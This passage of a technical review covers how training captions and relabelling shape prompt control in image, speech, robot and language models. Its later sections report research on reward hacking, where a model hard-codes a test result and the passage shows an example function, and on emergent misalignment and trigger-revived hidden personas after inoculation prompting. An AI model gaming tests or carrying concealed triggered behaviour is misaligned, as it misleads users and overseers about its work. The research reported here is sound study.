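| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced slightly less varied images by default than version 2.1 but followed requests better. By default, the generators drew mostly passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds, but some could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds when asked. Stronger guidance also reduced default variety and improved responses to requests. In Meta's model, raising guidance from 2 to 7.5 changed the default variety score from 0.839 to 0.802 and the request score from 0.261 to 0.315.

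Some requests failed, however. All four generators put pillows on beds that were supposed to have none. Stable Diffusion 3.5 large often drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to when asked. Users therefore can't control this detail through the prompt, even though the generator can draw it.

Lower variety is therefore mostly a default, and long captions probably make it easier to override, since the model copies Brack trained on long captions followed detailed prompts better. Nobody has yet run Teotia's test on generators that differ only in their training captions, which would answer the question more directly.

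Images from the same generator vary less between random seeds when the prompt is long (*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, 2025). Someone who wants ten different mugs needs to write ten different prompts, use a rewriter that varies its additions, or optimise the starting noise. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) optimised the noise for a group of images to make them differ from one another, which produced much more variety from a fixed prompt without retraining the generator. They showed this on two fast generators, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 Schnell, whose repetitiveness may come from the methods that made them fast.

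## Do captions set the limit on what users can ask for?

A more detailed prompt can override a generator's default only if the generator has learned what the extra words mean. If it learns this entirely from captions, users should be unable to specify anything the captions leave out. Gaps in captions do limit users' control, but most of the failures researchers have studied also have other causes, and several have become less common without any change to the captions.

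### A hypothesis that can fail

The hypothesis is that if the images, network and computing power stay the same, users can control through prompts only what the training captions describe. Chen and colleagues suggest something close to this. They found that training loss fell as captions contained more information, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

For an ideal learner, the limit follows from probability. Let f be one feature of an image, such as the time on a clock, and let r be everything else in the image. If the caption c depends only on r, then

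$$p(f\mid c,r)=p(f\mid r).$$

Once the rest of the picture is settled, changing the caption doesn't affect the time shown on the clock. Users could change the time only indirectly, for instance by asking for a kind of clock that usually shows a different time.

Real generators can get around this limit. They may learn a word from other pictures, such as learning "red" from pictures of cars and then using it to draw red mugs, or get its meaning from a text encoder trained on far more text than the captions. Later training can also add a signal that doesn't come from captions.

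If captions set the limit on what users can control, then adding a feature to the captions, and changing nothing else, should give users more control over that feature. If generators are already at that limit, improving the network while keeping the same captions should help very little. When a better network does help, the generator had not yet learned everything it could from its captions, so something other than the captions was limiting it.

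### Captions that state positions

DALL-E 3's developers blamed their captioner for the generator's trouble with positional phrases such as "to the left of". In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) found that such words are rare in training captions. In a sample from LAION, "left" appeared in 0.27% of captions, "behind" in 0.11% and "below" in 0.05%. "Left" was even rarer in the human-written captions for COCO photographs.

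The researchers had a vision-language model write new captions, called SPRIGHT, for about six million images, using two sentences to describe where things were and how large they were. "Left" then appeared in 24% of the new captions for LAION images. When people checked one sentence from each of a sample of SPRIGHT captions, they judged only about two thirds of the sentences correct.

Chatterjee and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 13,500 images, using the spatial caption half the time and an ordinary one otherwise. The model's spatial score on T2I-CompBench rose from 0.151 to 0.184. This compares the model before and after fine-tuning, so the extra training or the choice of images could have caused some of the gain. A second experiment gives a better comparison because it varied only the share of spatial captions.

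| Share of spatial captions | Spatial score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 0.178 |
| 75% | 0.161 |
| 100% | 0.140 |

Raising the share of spatial captions from 25% to 50%, with the same images, increased the score by 0.024, which supports the hypothesis. But the generator trained only on spatial captions did worse than the original because it often left out objects named in the prompt.

The choice of images mattered even more. Fine-tuning on 444 pictures with more than 18 objects each gave a score of 0.213, while 444 pictures with fewer than six objects each gave 0.131. Both sets had spatial captions, but a picture of one or two objects has few spatial relations to describe.

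Later work changed the pictures and the captions together. In *CoMPaSS*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) searched COCO for pairs of different objects that were prominent, close together, similar in size and barely overlapping. They cropped each photograph around the pair and wrote the caption from a template, such as "a cup on top of a couch". Fine-tuning on about 28,000 pairs raised FLUX.1 Dev's score on GenEval's position prompts from 0.26 to 0.56. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the clearer captions rather than the clearer pictures.

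Zhang and colleagues also found a problem that better captions may not solve. They took 6,320 phrases such as "A to the left of B" and checked which of three variants each text encoder placed closest to the original. One variant had the same meaning ("B to the right of A"), one reversed the relation, and one swapped the objects. T5-XXL placed the variant with the same meaning closest 4.8% of the time, and one version of CLIP did so for one phrase.

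If opposite instructions have nearly the same encoding, the image network has little information to distinguish them. The researchers therefore gave the network the word order again each time it used the text. With the same pictures and captions, this raised the position score from 0.39 to 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.56 to 0.60 for FLUX.1 Dev.

Captions that state spatial relations may not even teach the encoder to distinguish them. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) trained 24 image-text encoders from scratch on about 374,000 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation. Even when every caption did, the encoders told left from right at chance level (50.0%). These encoders learn by matching each image to its own caption among many others, and they can nearly always do that without distinguishing "left" from "right". The difference matters more in training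 a generator, which has to predict where the pixels go. But if its encoder gives both words almost the same vector, the generator starts at a disadvantage.

Researchers have also improved object placement without retraining the generator. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) uses a separately trained classifier to steer each image towards the requested spatial relation as the generator makes it. The table compares the methods on GenEval's position prompts.

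| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1 Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| SPRIGHT captions, 444 images | 0.11 | – |
| CoMPaSS, 500 pairs | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| CoMPaSS, all pairs | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Steering, generator unchanged | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Steering did at least as well as retraining on thousands of new captions. Both generators could therefore already draw many of the arrangements but didn't reliably connect them with the words. FLUX.1 Dev's large gain from 500 pairs also supports this. Captions that state positions can supply this connection, and so can a classifier that has already learned it.

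Narrow retraining can also make a model worse at other skills. According to *Data-Driven Loss Functions*, CoMPaSS lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's colour score from 0.85 to 0.71 and its counting score from 0.44 to 0.20. Its overall GenEval score still rose from 0.50 to 0.54, because the gain in its position score outweighed these losses.

More recent generators also improve with spatial data. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 14 generators to make pictures from 1,100 prompts full of spatial detail, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct each prompt to match the picture. Fine-tuning on the resulting 15,400 pairs improved three generators by 4.2% to 5.7%. As in CoMPaSS, both the pictures and the captions were new.

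### Writing in images

Zeng and colleagues tested more cleanly whether captions limit a generator, because they changed the network while keeping the same 168 million images and captions. They compared three designs on LongText-Bench, which checks whether the writing in an image matches a long prompt.

In a cross-attention network, the image tokens take information from the encoded caption. In single-stream and dual-stream networks, image and text tokens form one sequence and exchange information in both directions. A single-stream network processes both kinds of token with the same weights, while a dual-stream network has separate weights for each. The researchers also tried a larger adapter, the small network that converts the text encoder's output for the image network.

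| Design | Parameters (billions) | Score, small adapter | Score, larger adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 0.89 | 0.211 | 0.414 |
| Single-stream | 0.82 | 0.293 | 0.472 |
| Dual-stream | 1.24 | 0.439 | 0.576 |

Switching from cross-attention to dual-stream more than doubled the score. The dual-stream network is also about 40% larger, which may explain some of the gain. But the larger adapter nearly doubled the cross-attention score while adding only about 2% to the parameters. The captions contained information about the writing that the original network did not use.

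The images set a limit too. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of their 12 image collections, only TextAtlas, whose images are full of writing, gave more than a low score. The mix of collections also mattered. The cross-attention network scored 0.211 when text-rich collections supplied 10.4% of the training images. Sampling every collection equally raised their share to 17% (two of the 12) and the score to 0.335. Dropping three other collections raised these to 22% and 0.453. Both changes also altered the rest of the mix, so the extra writing may not account for the whole gain.

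Low resolution was another obstacle. When the final model moved from 256-pixel to 512-pixel training, its score rose from 0.75 to 0.92. The gain was about as large when the 512-pixel images excluded the text-rich collections. The model had presumably learned much about letters already but couldn't draw small ones clearly.

The captions may still have mattered, since those for two of the collections quoted the exact wording in the image. Testing the same pictures with that wording removed from the captions would show how much a generator learns from the letters in the images and how much from captions that spell them out, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this.

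### Rewarding correct images

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can improve prompt adherence without new captioned images. In the usual procedure, as described in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), the generator makes images for a set of training prompts, a program scores how well each image meets its prompt, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. When a prompt asks for text in the image, the program reads that text and counts the characters that differ from the request.

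*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied this approach to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at drawing requested text rose from 0.59 to 0.92. TempFlow-GRPO later reached 0.97 on GenEval with fewer training steps.

In principle, rewards can even teach a word that no caption explained. Many methods penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour p₀. The ideal result is then

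$$p^{*}(x\mid c)=\frac{p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z(c)},$$

where r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose no caption mentioned the colour of a mug, so the prompt "red mug" produces a red one 30% of the time, just as "mug" does. If a red mug earns a reward of 1, any other earns 0, and β is 0.25, the share of red mugs rises to 96%. This works only if the encoder gives "red mug" and "mug" different vectors. The generator must also draw a red mug occasionally, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward.

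So captions aren't an absolute limit. The scoring program supplies the missing connection between word and picture, much as the classifier did for positions. But it also makes errors, and a generator can learn to exploit them. Flow-GRPO's GenEval result came from training on GenEval's scoring method and testing on other prompts from the same benchmark. Since that scorer often misjudges newer generators, the 0.95 may reflect how well the model fits the scorer more than how well it gives users what they ask for.

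The gains can be narrow, as they were for BLIP3o-NEXT, another generator. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, training it on the GenEval reward raised its GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.90 but left its DPG-Bench score at 81.9. Training it on a text reward raised its LongText-Bench score from 0.110 to 0.153 but lowered its DPG-Bench score from 82.0 to 79.8. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that widely used rewards all tend to miss visual artifacts, so training on them can produce flawed images that still score well.

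### Clocks that show 10:10

Watch advertisements nearly always show the time as 10:10, and image generators tend to do the same even when the prompt gives another time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested this in October 2026 on 52 models available through Magnific, a commercial image platform. Each picture had to contain three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in an order that changed between rounds.

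The description of the clocks stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed. One version gave no time, another gave the times in digits, and a third described where the hands should point. For 2:35, it put the hour hand seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3. The last version added a plain drawing of three dials with the hands in the right places.

Two AI models from different companies read every clock without knowing the request or which generator had drawn it. They agreed on 96% of the clocks. A third model read the disputed ones, and Cazzaniga decided the few that were still unresolved. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the target and the hour hand was within 0.6 of an hour.

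The 20 current models drew each scene three times, with these results:

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawn reference | 75% | 2% |

Two models couldn't accept a drawing. In the other 18, using a drawing instead of digits raised the success rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28 to 45). Describing the hands gave no clear benefit over digits (−4 points, interval −10 to 1). The drawing's advantage was larger under stricter limits on the hands, where 69% of images were fully correct with a drawing and 19% with digits.

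Cazzaniga repeated the test with 12 of the models on a second platform, Higgsfield. These models succeeded 54% of the time with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The same models had scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific, so the platform made little difference.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. On Magnific, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew all nine images correctly with every kind of request. MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 whether the request gave no time, the time in digits or a description, but it got all nine right with the drawing. Krea 2 got none right even with the drawing.

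The drawing supplied the angles, but some models also copied its plain, flat look, and a simpler dial may be easier to draw or to read. The platforms may also have rewritten the prompts without showing the changes.

### Are the pictures or the captions to blame?

Cazzaniga suspects that generators draw clocks at 10:10 because advertising photographs usually show them that way, but didn't test this. Such a skew in the training pictures would explain why a generator draws 10:10 when the prompt doesn't specify a time, but it doesn't fully explain why the generator draws the wrong time when the prompt does specify one.

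Suppose a training set has a million pictures of clocks, 70% of them at 10:10 and the rest spread evenly over the other 719 minutes on the dial. About 417 pictures would show 2:35. If every caption gave the correct time, an ideal learner would draw 2:35 on request, though it would have few examples to learn from. If no caption gave the time, it would draw 10:10 in 70% of its pictures, whatever time the user asked for. MAI Image 2.5 behaved much like the learner trained without times in its captions.

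Recaptioning may not help much here, because vision-language models often misread clocks. A captioner could leave out the time or state the wrong one. An experiment with more varied clocks also shows that the captions can't be the whole problem.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, built a training set of 10,406 clock images covering 712 of the 720 possible times, in which 10:10 was no more common than other times. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these images in two ways, giving it the time either as ordinary text or as the angles of the two hands. For an hour h and minute m, the angles, measured clockwise from 12, are

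$$\theta_h=2\pi\,\frac{(h\bmod 12)+m/60}{12},\qquad \theta_m=2\pi\,\frac{m}{60}.$$

At 2:35 the hour hand is at 77.5° and the minute hand is at 210°. The researchers represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° have similar values. A small network then turned the sines and cosines into tokens that replaced words in the prompt.

An image counted as correct if both hands were within 6° of the target. The original generator and the version fine-tuned on text each got less than 1% of images right. With the angle tokens, accuracy was 63% to 78%, depending on which of three automatic readers judged the clocks. So removing the skew and stating the time in the text wasn't enough to make this generator draw the right time reliably.

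When Güzelant and colleagues supplied the angles as plain numbers instead of sines and cosines, accuracy fell back below 1%. During training, they also restricted each angle token to the part of the picture that contained its hand. Without this restriction, accuracy was only about 10%.

The experiment doesn't rule out a role for captions. The training set had only about 14 pictures for each minute on the dial, the researchers didn't retrain the text encoder, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022. The GPT 2.5 models drew the right times from digits alone, so ordinary text can be enough for a better system. The wrong times on the clocks most likely come from a combination of skewed pictures, captions that omit or misstate the time, and networks that can't easily turn a time into angles for the two hands.

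Generators have similar trouble with fractions of round objects. Güzelant and colleagues asked four generators for a given share of a pizza or pie, and about 20% of the results were within ten percentage points of the request. A generator that always drew half a pizza would do about as well. With angle tokens and a new set of training pictures, accuracy rose to 89.5%.

### Negation

Captions describe what is in a picture and seldom mention what isn't. The caption for a picture of a bare desk is unlikely to say that there is no lamp, because too many other things are missing to list them all. In training, the word "lamp" therefore nearly always appears with a picture of a lamp, and a generator may learn to draw one even when the prompt says "without a lamp".

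The errors fit this account. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) uses more than 900,000 images to compare the results of prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with those of matching positive prompts. Depending on the model, the unwanted thing appeared with both prompts in 8% to 19% of the comparisons, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. In most of the rest, the thing was too faint to judge even with the positive prompt. The models essentially never drew the thing only when the prompt ruled it out.

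If captions were the main cause, adding negation to them should help. Chatterjee and colleagues tried this on a small scale by changing captions such as "a man is to the right of a dog" to "a man is not to the left of a dog". On prompts that used only negation, the spatial score barely rose, from 0.066 to 0.069. This is a weak test, partly because the two captions don't mean the same thing, since a man who isn't to the left of a dog could be standing behind it.

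Changing the text encoder has given conflicting results. *Know "No" Better* (2025) describes NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to understand negation. Using it in Stable Diffusion raised the success rate from 20% to 94% on ten prompts of the form "a realistic photo of a scene without [object]". But *NegT2IBench* (2026), which has 4,800 prompts, reports that the same encoder raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

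The tests measure different things. In the ten-prompt test, a generator succeeds if the object is missing, whatever else it draws. *NegT2IBench* also negates attributes and relations, so a generator may have to draw a cup that isn't red. An encoder that only weakens the words after "without" could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Users can often rule out an object even if no training caption contained the word "without". A language model can delete the unwanted object from the prompt, and a method that does this scored 100% on the ten-prompt test. This approach won't help if the generator adds the object by default, as with pillows on a bed. Some systems also accept a separate negative prompt, which replaces the blank caption in classifier-free guidance and steers the sampler away from pictures that match it.

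### Long prompts

Generators also become less accurate as prompts get longer. Chen and colleagues describe two benchmarks that show this. On DetailMaster, generators depict characters' attributes and locations, and relations between things, less accurately when prompts are longer. On LongT2IBench, the match between picture and prompt gets steadily worse as the number of words rises.

Part of the reason generators do worse on longer prompts may be that the training captions were shorter than the prompts, or that the text encoder cuts off the end of the prompt. But longer prompts also usually ask for more things, and a generator may have trouble drawing them all. TIIF-Bench, another benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, separates length from content by giving each prompt a longer version with the same meaning. The strongest models did about equally well on both versions, so the amount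 of content is probably a bigger problem for them than the number of words.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Most of these studies changed several things at once. For each failure, the table lists an experiment that would change one possible cause at a time.

| Failure | Likely causes | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in the wrong positions | Captions rarely state positions; encoders barely distinguish opposite relations; pictures contain few objects | Train on the same pictures with and without positions in the captions, using two different text encoders |
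| Wrong or garbled writing | Few pictures contain writing; low resolution; the network makes poor use of the text | Keep the pictures and network the same, and remove the quoted wording from some of the captions |
| Clocks at 10:10 | Skewed pictures; missing or wrong times in captions; times that are hard to convert into angles | Train four generators, on skewed or evenly spread times, with or without correct times in the captions |
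| Unwanted objects despite "without" | Captions rarely mention absent things; encoders handle negation badly; the object is a default | Add true statements about absent things to the captions of the same pictures, then test prompts that also require other objects to stay |
| Errors on long prompts | Too many things to draw; short training captions; encoders that cut off the text | Vary prompt length and the number of requested objects separately, on generators trained with short or long captions |

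## Does relabelling data make other models easier to give goals to?

Recaptioning keeps the pictures and rewrites their captions. Developers have tried the same with recorded speech, robot movements and written answers, where they often call it relabelling. Relabelling often lets people control details that the old text left out. But a robot can sometimes guess what to do from what it sees and ignore the new text, and no label can guarantee that a request matches what the person wanted.

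### Speech

A text-to-speech model reads a transcript aloud. People may also want to choose the accent, pace or recording quality, but large speech collections rarely describe how the speaker sounds.

In *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations*, Lyth and King (2024) automatically generated the missing descriptions for 45,000 hours of English audiobooks. Software measured pitch, speaking rate, background noise and reverberation, and sorted each measurement into one of seven levels with names such as "quite fast". A classifier labelled the accent, and the collection already had gender labels from another model. A language model then turned these keywords into sentences, such as a description of a woman with a deep voice and a Hungarian accent speaking slowly in an echoey room.

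To test the trained model, Lyth and King wrote new descriptions and ran classifiers on the speech it produced. The speech matched the requested gender 94% of the time and the requested accent 68% of the time. The requests were balanced, so a model that ignored the description would have matched the gender only about half the time. Pitch, pace and noise also followed the descriptions fairly well. Reverberation didn't, and they don't know why.

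The researchers suspect that wrong labels and rare accents caused the weaker accent result of 68%. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the same classifier labelled the training data and marked the results. If the classifier mistook one accent for another, the model could learn the mistake and its output would still be marked correct.

Thirty listeners also rated, on a five-point scale, how well speech matched its description. The model's speech scored 3.88, while the real recordings that the descriptions came from scored 3.62, partly because some labels were wrong. Audiobox, another system that takes descriptions, scored 3.19, but it differs from the model in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of the labels.

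Labelling the recording quality also let users ask for an excellent recording and get one, even though only about 1% of the training audio was high fidelity and the rest came from amateur recordings. On PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality, the model scored 3.84, close to the 4.15 of real high-fidelity speech. Lyth and King hoped users could also get excellent recordings of accents that appear only in poor ones, much as an image generator can draw a white mug in dim light if its training captions state both colour and lighting. They tested quality on 20 sentences and didn't test those accents separately.

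### Robots

Many robots learn by copying demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely. Each recording usually comes with a short command such as "pick up the cup". The trained network, called a policy, turns camera images and a command into movements.

In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) relabelled 80,000 kitchen demonstrations that had only 551 different commands between them. Crowd workers described 2,800 of the demonstrations in their own words. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on these descriptions, then used it to match all the demonstrations with suitable descriptions from a list of 18,719. Their method, DIAL, kept only the matches with high enough confidence.

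They trained every policy in the table on the original commands and the crowd workers' descriptions, plus the extra labels in the first column. They then tested each policy on 60 instructions that were not in the training data.

| Extra labels | Number | Accurate (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.5 |
| Old labels with synonyms swapped in | – | – | 27.5 |
| Language model's suggestions, made without the images | – | – | 30.0 |
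| CLIP, high confidence | 17,013 | 76.0 | 56.3 |
| CLIP, medium confidence | 38,516 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| CLIP, low confidence | 128,422 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| CLIP, ten labels for every recording | 800,000 | 57.0 | 35.0 |

Each policy had 80 trials, so a gap of ten points could be due to chance. The larger differences resemble the findings for images. New labels helped when they were based on the recording and mostly right, while hundreds of thousands of less accurate ones didn't help. Rewording the old labels without looking at the recording appears to have done harm.

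The crowd workers and CLIP saw only the first and last frames of each recording, so their labels could describe where the can ended up but not which way the gripper approached it. This wouldn't matter for an image generator, where the finished picture is all the user wants, but someone giving a robot a full glass may care a great deal about how it moves.

*FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added descriptions of how the robot moved. A vision-language model used frames from throughout each recording to describe which arm the robot used, where it touched the object and what path it took. People then corrected the mistakes. The average instruction grew from 9 words to 97. The researchers trained policies on seven mixtures of short and detailed instructions and tested them on a real two-armed robot. Most tests kept the scene nearly the same and changed one detail of the instruction, such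 as whether to approach an object from above or from the side. This tests fine control more directly than the usual image benchmarks do. Scores are out of 100.

| Instructions in training | Colour | Pose | Approach | Rotation | Arm | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 22 | 24 | 60 | 76 | 60 | 49.9 |
| Half short, half detailed | 40 | 47 | 78 | 86 | 64 | 62.7 |
| Detailed only | 25 | 41 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 54.4 |

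The even mixture did best, as did a mixture of alt-text and descriptive captions in Apple's GenEval test. Hu and colleagues give a reason similar to the one for images: people's commands are short, and a policy trained only on long commands gets little practice with short ones.

Changing the mixture of detailed and short instructions also changed the recordings, because the detailed instructions came with 5,872 selected recordings and the short ones with all 86,662. The paper's description of the experiment as changing only the language therefore isn't quite right. It is hard to tell how much the difference in recordings mattered, because elsewhere the paper describes applying the mixture at a later stage of training.

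Detailed labels hardly helped with a combination the robot had never practised. They raised its score from 0 to only 10 when the instruction was to use the left hand to put something in the bowl on the right.

### Why a robot can ignore its instructions

A robot sees the scene before it acts, and the scene often gives the task away. If a policy faces a chest of drawers and nearly every such recording shows a person opening a drawer, it can copy the recordings well without using the command. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, express this with the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action a once the policy has the observation o:

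$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid \ell,o).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the action before reading the instruction, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Better labels can shrink the second term but can't raise the first, which depends only on what the robot did in the recordings.

Suppose 95% of the recordings with a chest of drawers show someone opening a drawer and 5% show someone closing one. Even perfect labels then add only 0.29 bits of information about which action to take, and a policy that ignores them is right 95% of the time. With an even split, the labels add a full bit, and a policy that ignores them fails half the time.

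Glossop and colleagues therefore added new behaviour as well as new text. They started with recordings of robots driving and had a Gemini model describe what each robot did. Where the robot could have gone another way, Gemini also proposed an alternative, such as "turn right at the orange table". A simpler policy that understood only commands like "turn left" supplied the movements for each alternative.

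The researchers compared two otherwise identical policies on 27 navigation tasks. The one trained only on descriptions of the real recordings drove competently but mostly did not follow its instructions. Adding the alternatives to the training data roughly doubled the success rate, even though human judges found only about 70% of the alternative labels correct. In a second experiment with a robot arm, both kinds of policy did about equally well when the scene allowed only one obvious task. With distracting objects added, the policy trained with the alternatives succeeded twice as often as the other.

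Image generators have less of this problem. At the highest noise levels, the noisy image shows almost nothing of the picture, so the caption is the main clue to what the picture should contain. DIAL probably worked without invented movements because its kitchen scenes often held several objects and different demonstrators had done different things with them.

### Writing the question after the answer

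For a language model, the recorded behaviour is text. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took 502,000 passages from web pages and trained a model to label each one with an instruction that the passage would answer. They then had a model rate the pairs and kept about one in twelve.

A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on these pairs and 3,200 human-written examples beat an older OpenAI model in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Guanaco, the same base model fine-tuned on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source, won 71.8%. But in tests on a smaller model, adding unfiltered web passages did not improve results, no matter how many the researchers used.

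The filtering changes which answers the model learns from, so the gain doesn't come from the new instructions alone. A photograph is a reasonable response to any accurate caption of it, while a web passage may be a poor response to every question someone might ask, in which case no instruction will make it a good example.

Li and colleagues also added a sentence to each training example to mark its source. The human-written answers came with a request to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the web passages came with a different request. This let the model learn from both without blending their styles.

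### Training prompts that ask for the wrong thing

In October 2025, two teams published inoculation prompting, a way to use such added sentences to keep a model from learning an unwanted habit. It applies when the training answers contain both wanted and unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the answers unchanged, adds a training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and removes that prompt when the model is deployed.

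In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would then use both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English, though often still in capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the researchers added the prompt only to the Spanish half. The model then answered in French.

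The Spanish result fits the way image generators fill in details that a prompt omits. If every Spanish answer follows a request for Spanish, the model sees no examples of speaking Spanish unasked. An image generator trained from scratch this way would have no clear default, but GPT-4.1 already answered in English by default.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. In ordinary language-model training, the push towards a token in the training answer depends on the probability p that the model already gives it:

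$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p,$$

where z is the model's raw score for that token. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 after an English question. The push is then 0.99. If the prompt has already asked for Spanish and the probability is 0.95, the push is only 0.05, and the model has little reason to change its general habits.

The wording has to describe the trait for this to work. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. A prompt that closely resembled one that worked, but didn't mention any flaw in the code, had no such effect.

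In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on training data in which every answer cheated by hard-coding the result needed to pass the one test shown in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the added request. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model also wrote more correct solutions than it had before the training. The method also reduced flattery, rudeness and reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews.

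The method is sensitive to the prompt's wording. In the flattery experiment, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" became much less effective when the researchers changed its first word to "Respond". Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

Inoculation can also hide a habit without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Asked its name in the format of those training questions, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but close to 100% of the time with it.

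The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases, much as a request for a desk "without a lamp" can produce a lamp. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating the prompt often still triggers the behaviour when developers use an invented word in place of an ordinary prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers are prompts that produce internal activity similar to that of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does.

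Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehave less when the training answers are their own. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, no longer misbehaved after harmless or opposite prompts. It still gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after the exact inoculation prompt, compared with about 22% when the training answers came from another model. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, which is probably closer to training a model on its own answers.

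### How instructions differ from captions

In all these fields, as with images, people gained control over a feature when the text stated it, the statements were mostly right, and the recordings differed in that feature. But anyone can check a caption against the finished picture it describes, while an instruction to an agent may concern things that no recording shows.

A user might ask a model to "tidy the desk, but don't throw away any papers". A recording of someone tidying a desk may show that no papers went into the bin, but not whether the person was avoiding that or had no papers to throw away. A labeller could truthfully add "without throwing away papers" to thousands of recordings, or just as truthfully "without breaking the window". A model can learn what a prohibition changes only if its training data also shows what people do when nobody has imposed it.

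Relabelling also can't add situations that the recordings don't contain. If no demonstrator ever met a jammed drawer, relabelling the recordings won't teach a robot how to handle one. The labels in *FineVLA* include failures and how the robot recovered from them, but only those that were recorded.

A description written afterwards can also lose the purpose of an action. Suppose a demonstrator tries to put an apple in a bowl but drops it on the table. "Drop the apple next to the bowl" would be an accurate label, and a robot could learn from it to drop apples on request, but the label omits that the drop was a mistake. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a general-purpose robot model, uses training prompts that can preserve such facts because they describe how well the robot did the task as well as what the task was.

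### Three conditions for stating a goal in words

For a person to get what they want from a model by asking for it, three things have to be true:

- The person can express the goal in terms that the model has learned.
- The model acts on those terms.
- The words capture what the person wanted.

Relabelling helps most by expanding the set of terms a model can follow. Before Lyth and King added descriptions, their audiobook collection had no text from which a model could learn to produce a Hungarian accent on request.

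Relabelling also helps make a model follow text, but only where the text provides information that the model can't get more easily elsewhere. The navigation policy trained on relabelled recordings had accurate descriptions for many of its movements, but it still drove according to the scene instead of the instructions. Similarly, the generators drew clocks at 10:10 whatever time the prompt gave, though the reasons probably go beyond their captions.

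Even when a model understands a request and carries it out, the result can be wrong. Suppose someone asks a coding model for a function that makes this test pass: `count_vowels("banana") == 3`. The model returns:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    return 3
```

Wichers and colleagues built their training data from solutions that pass a test without doing what the person wanted. For example, a person may want a function that counts vowels in any word but not say so because it seems obvious. A model that can tell what will pass the test may then write code that passes but doesn't work for other words.

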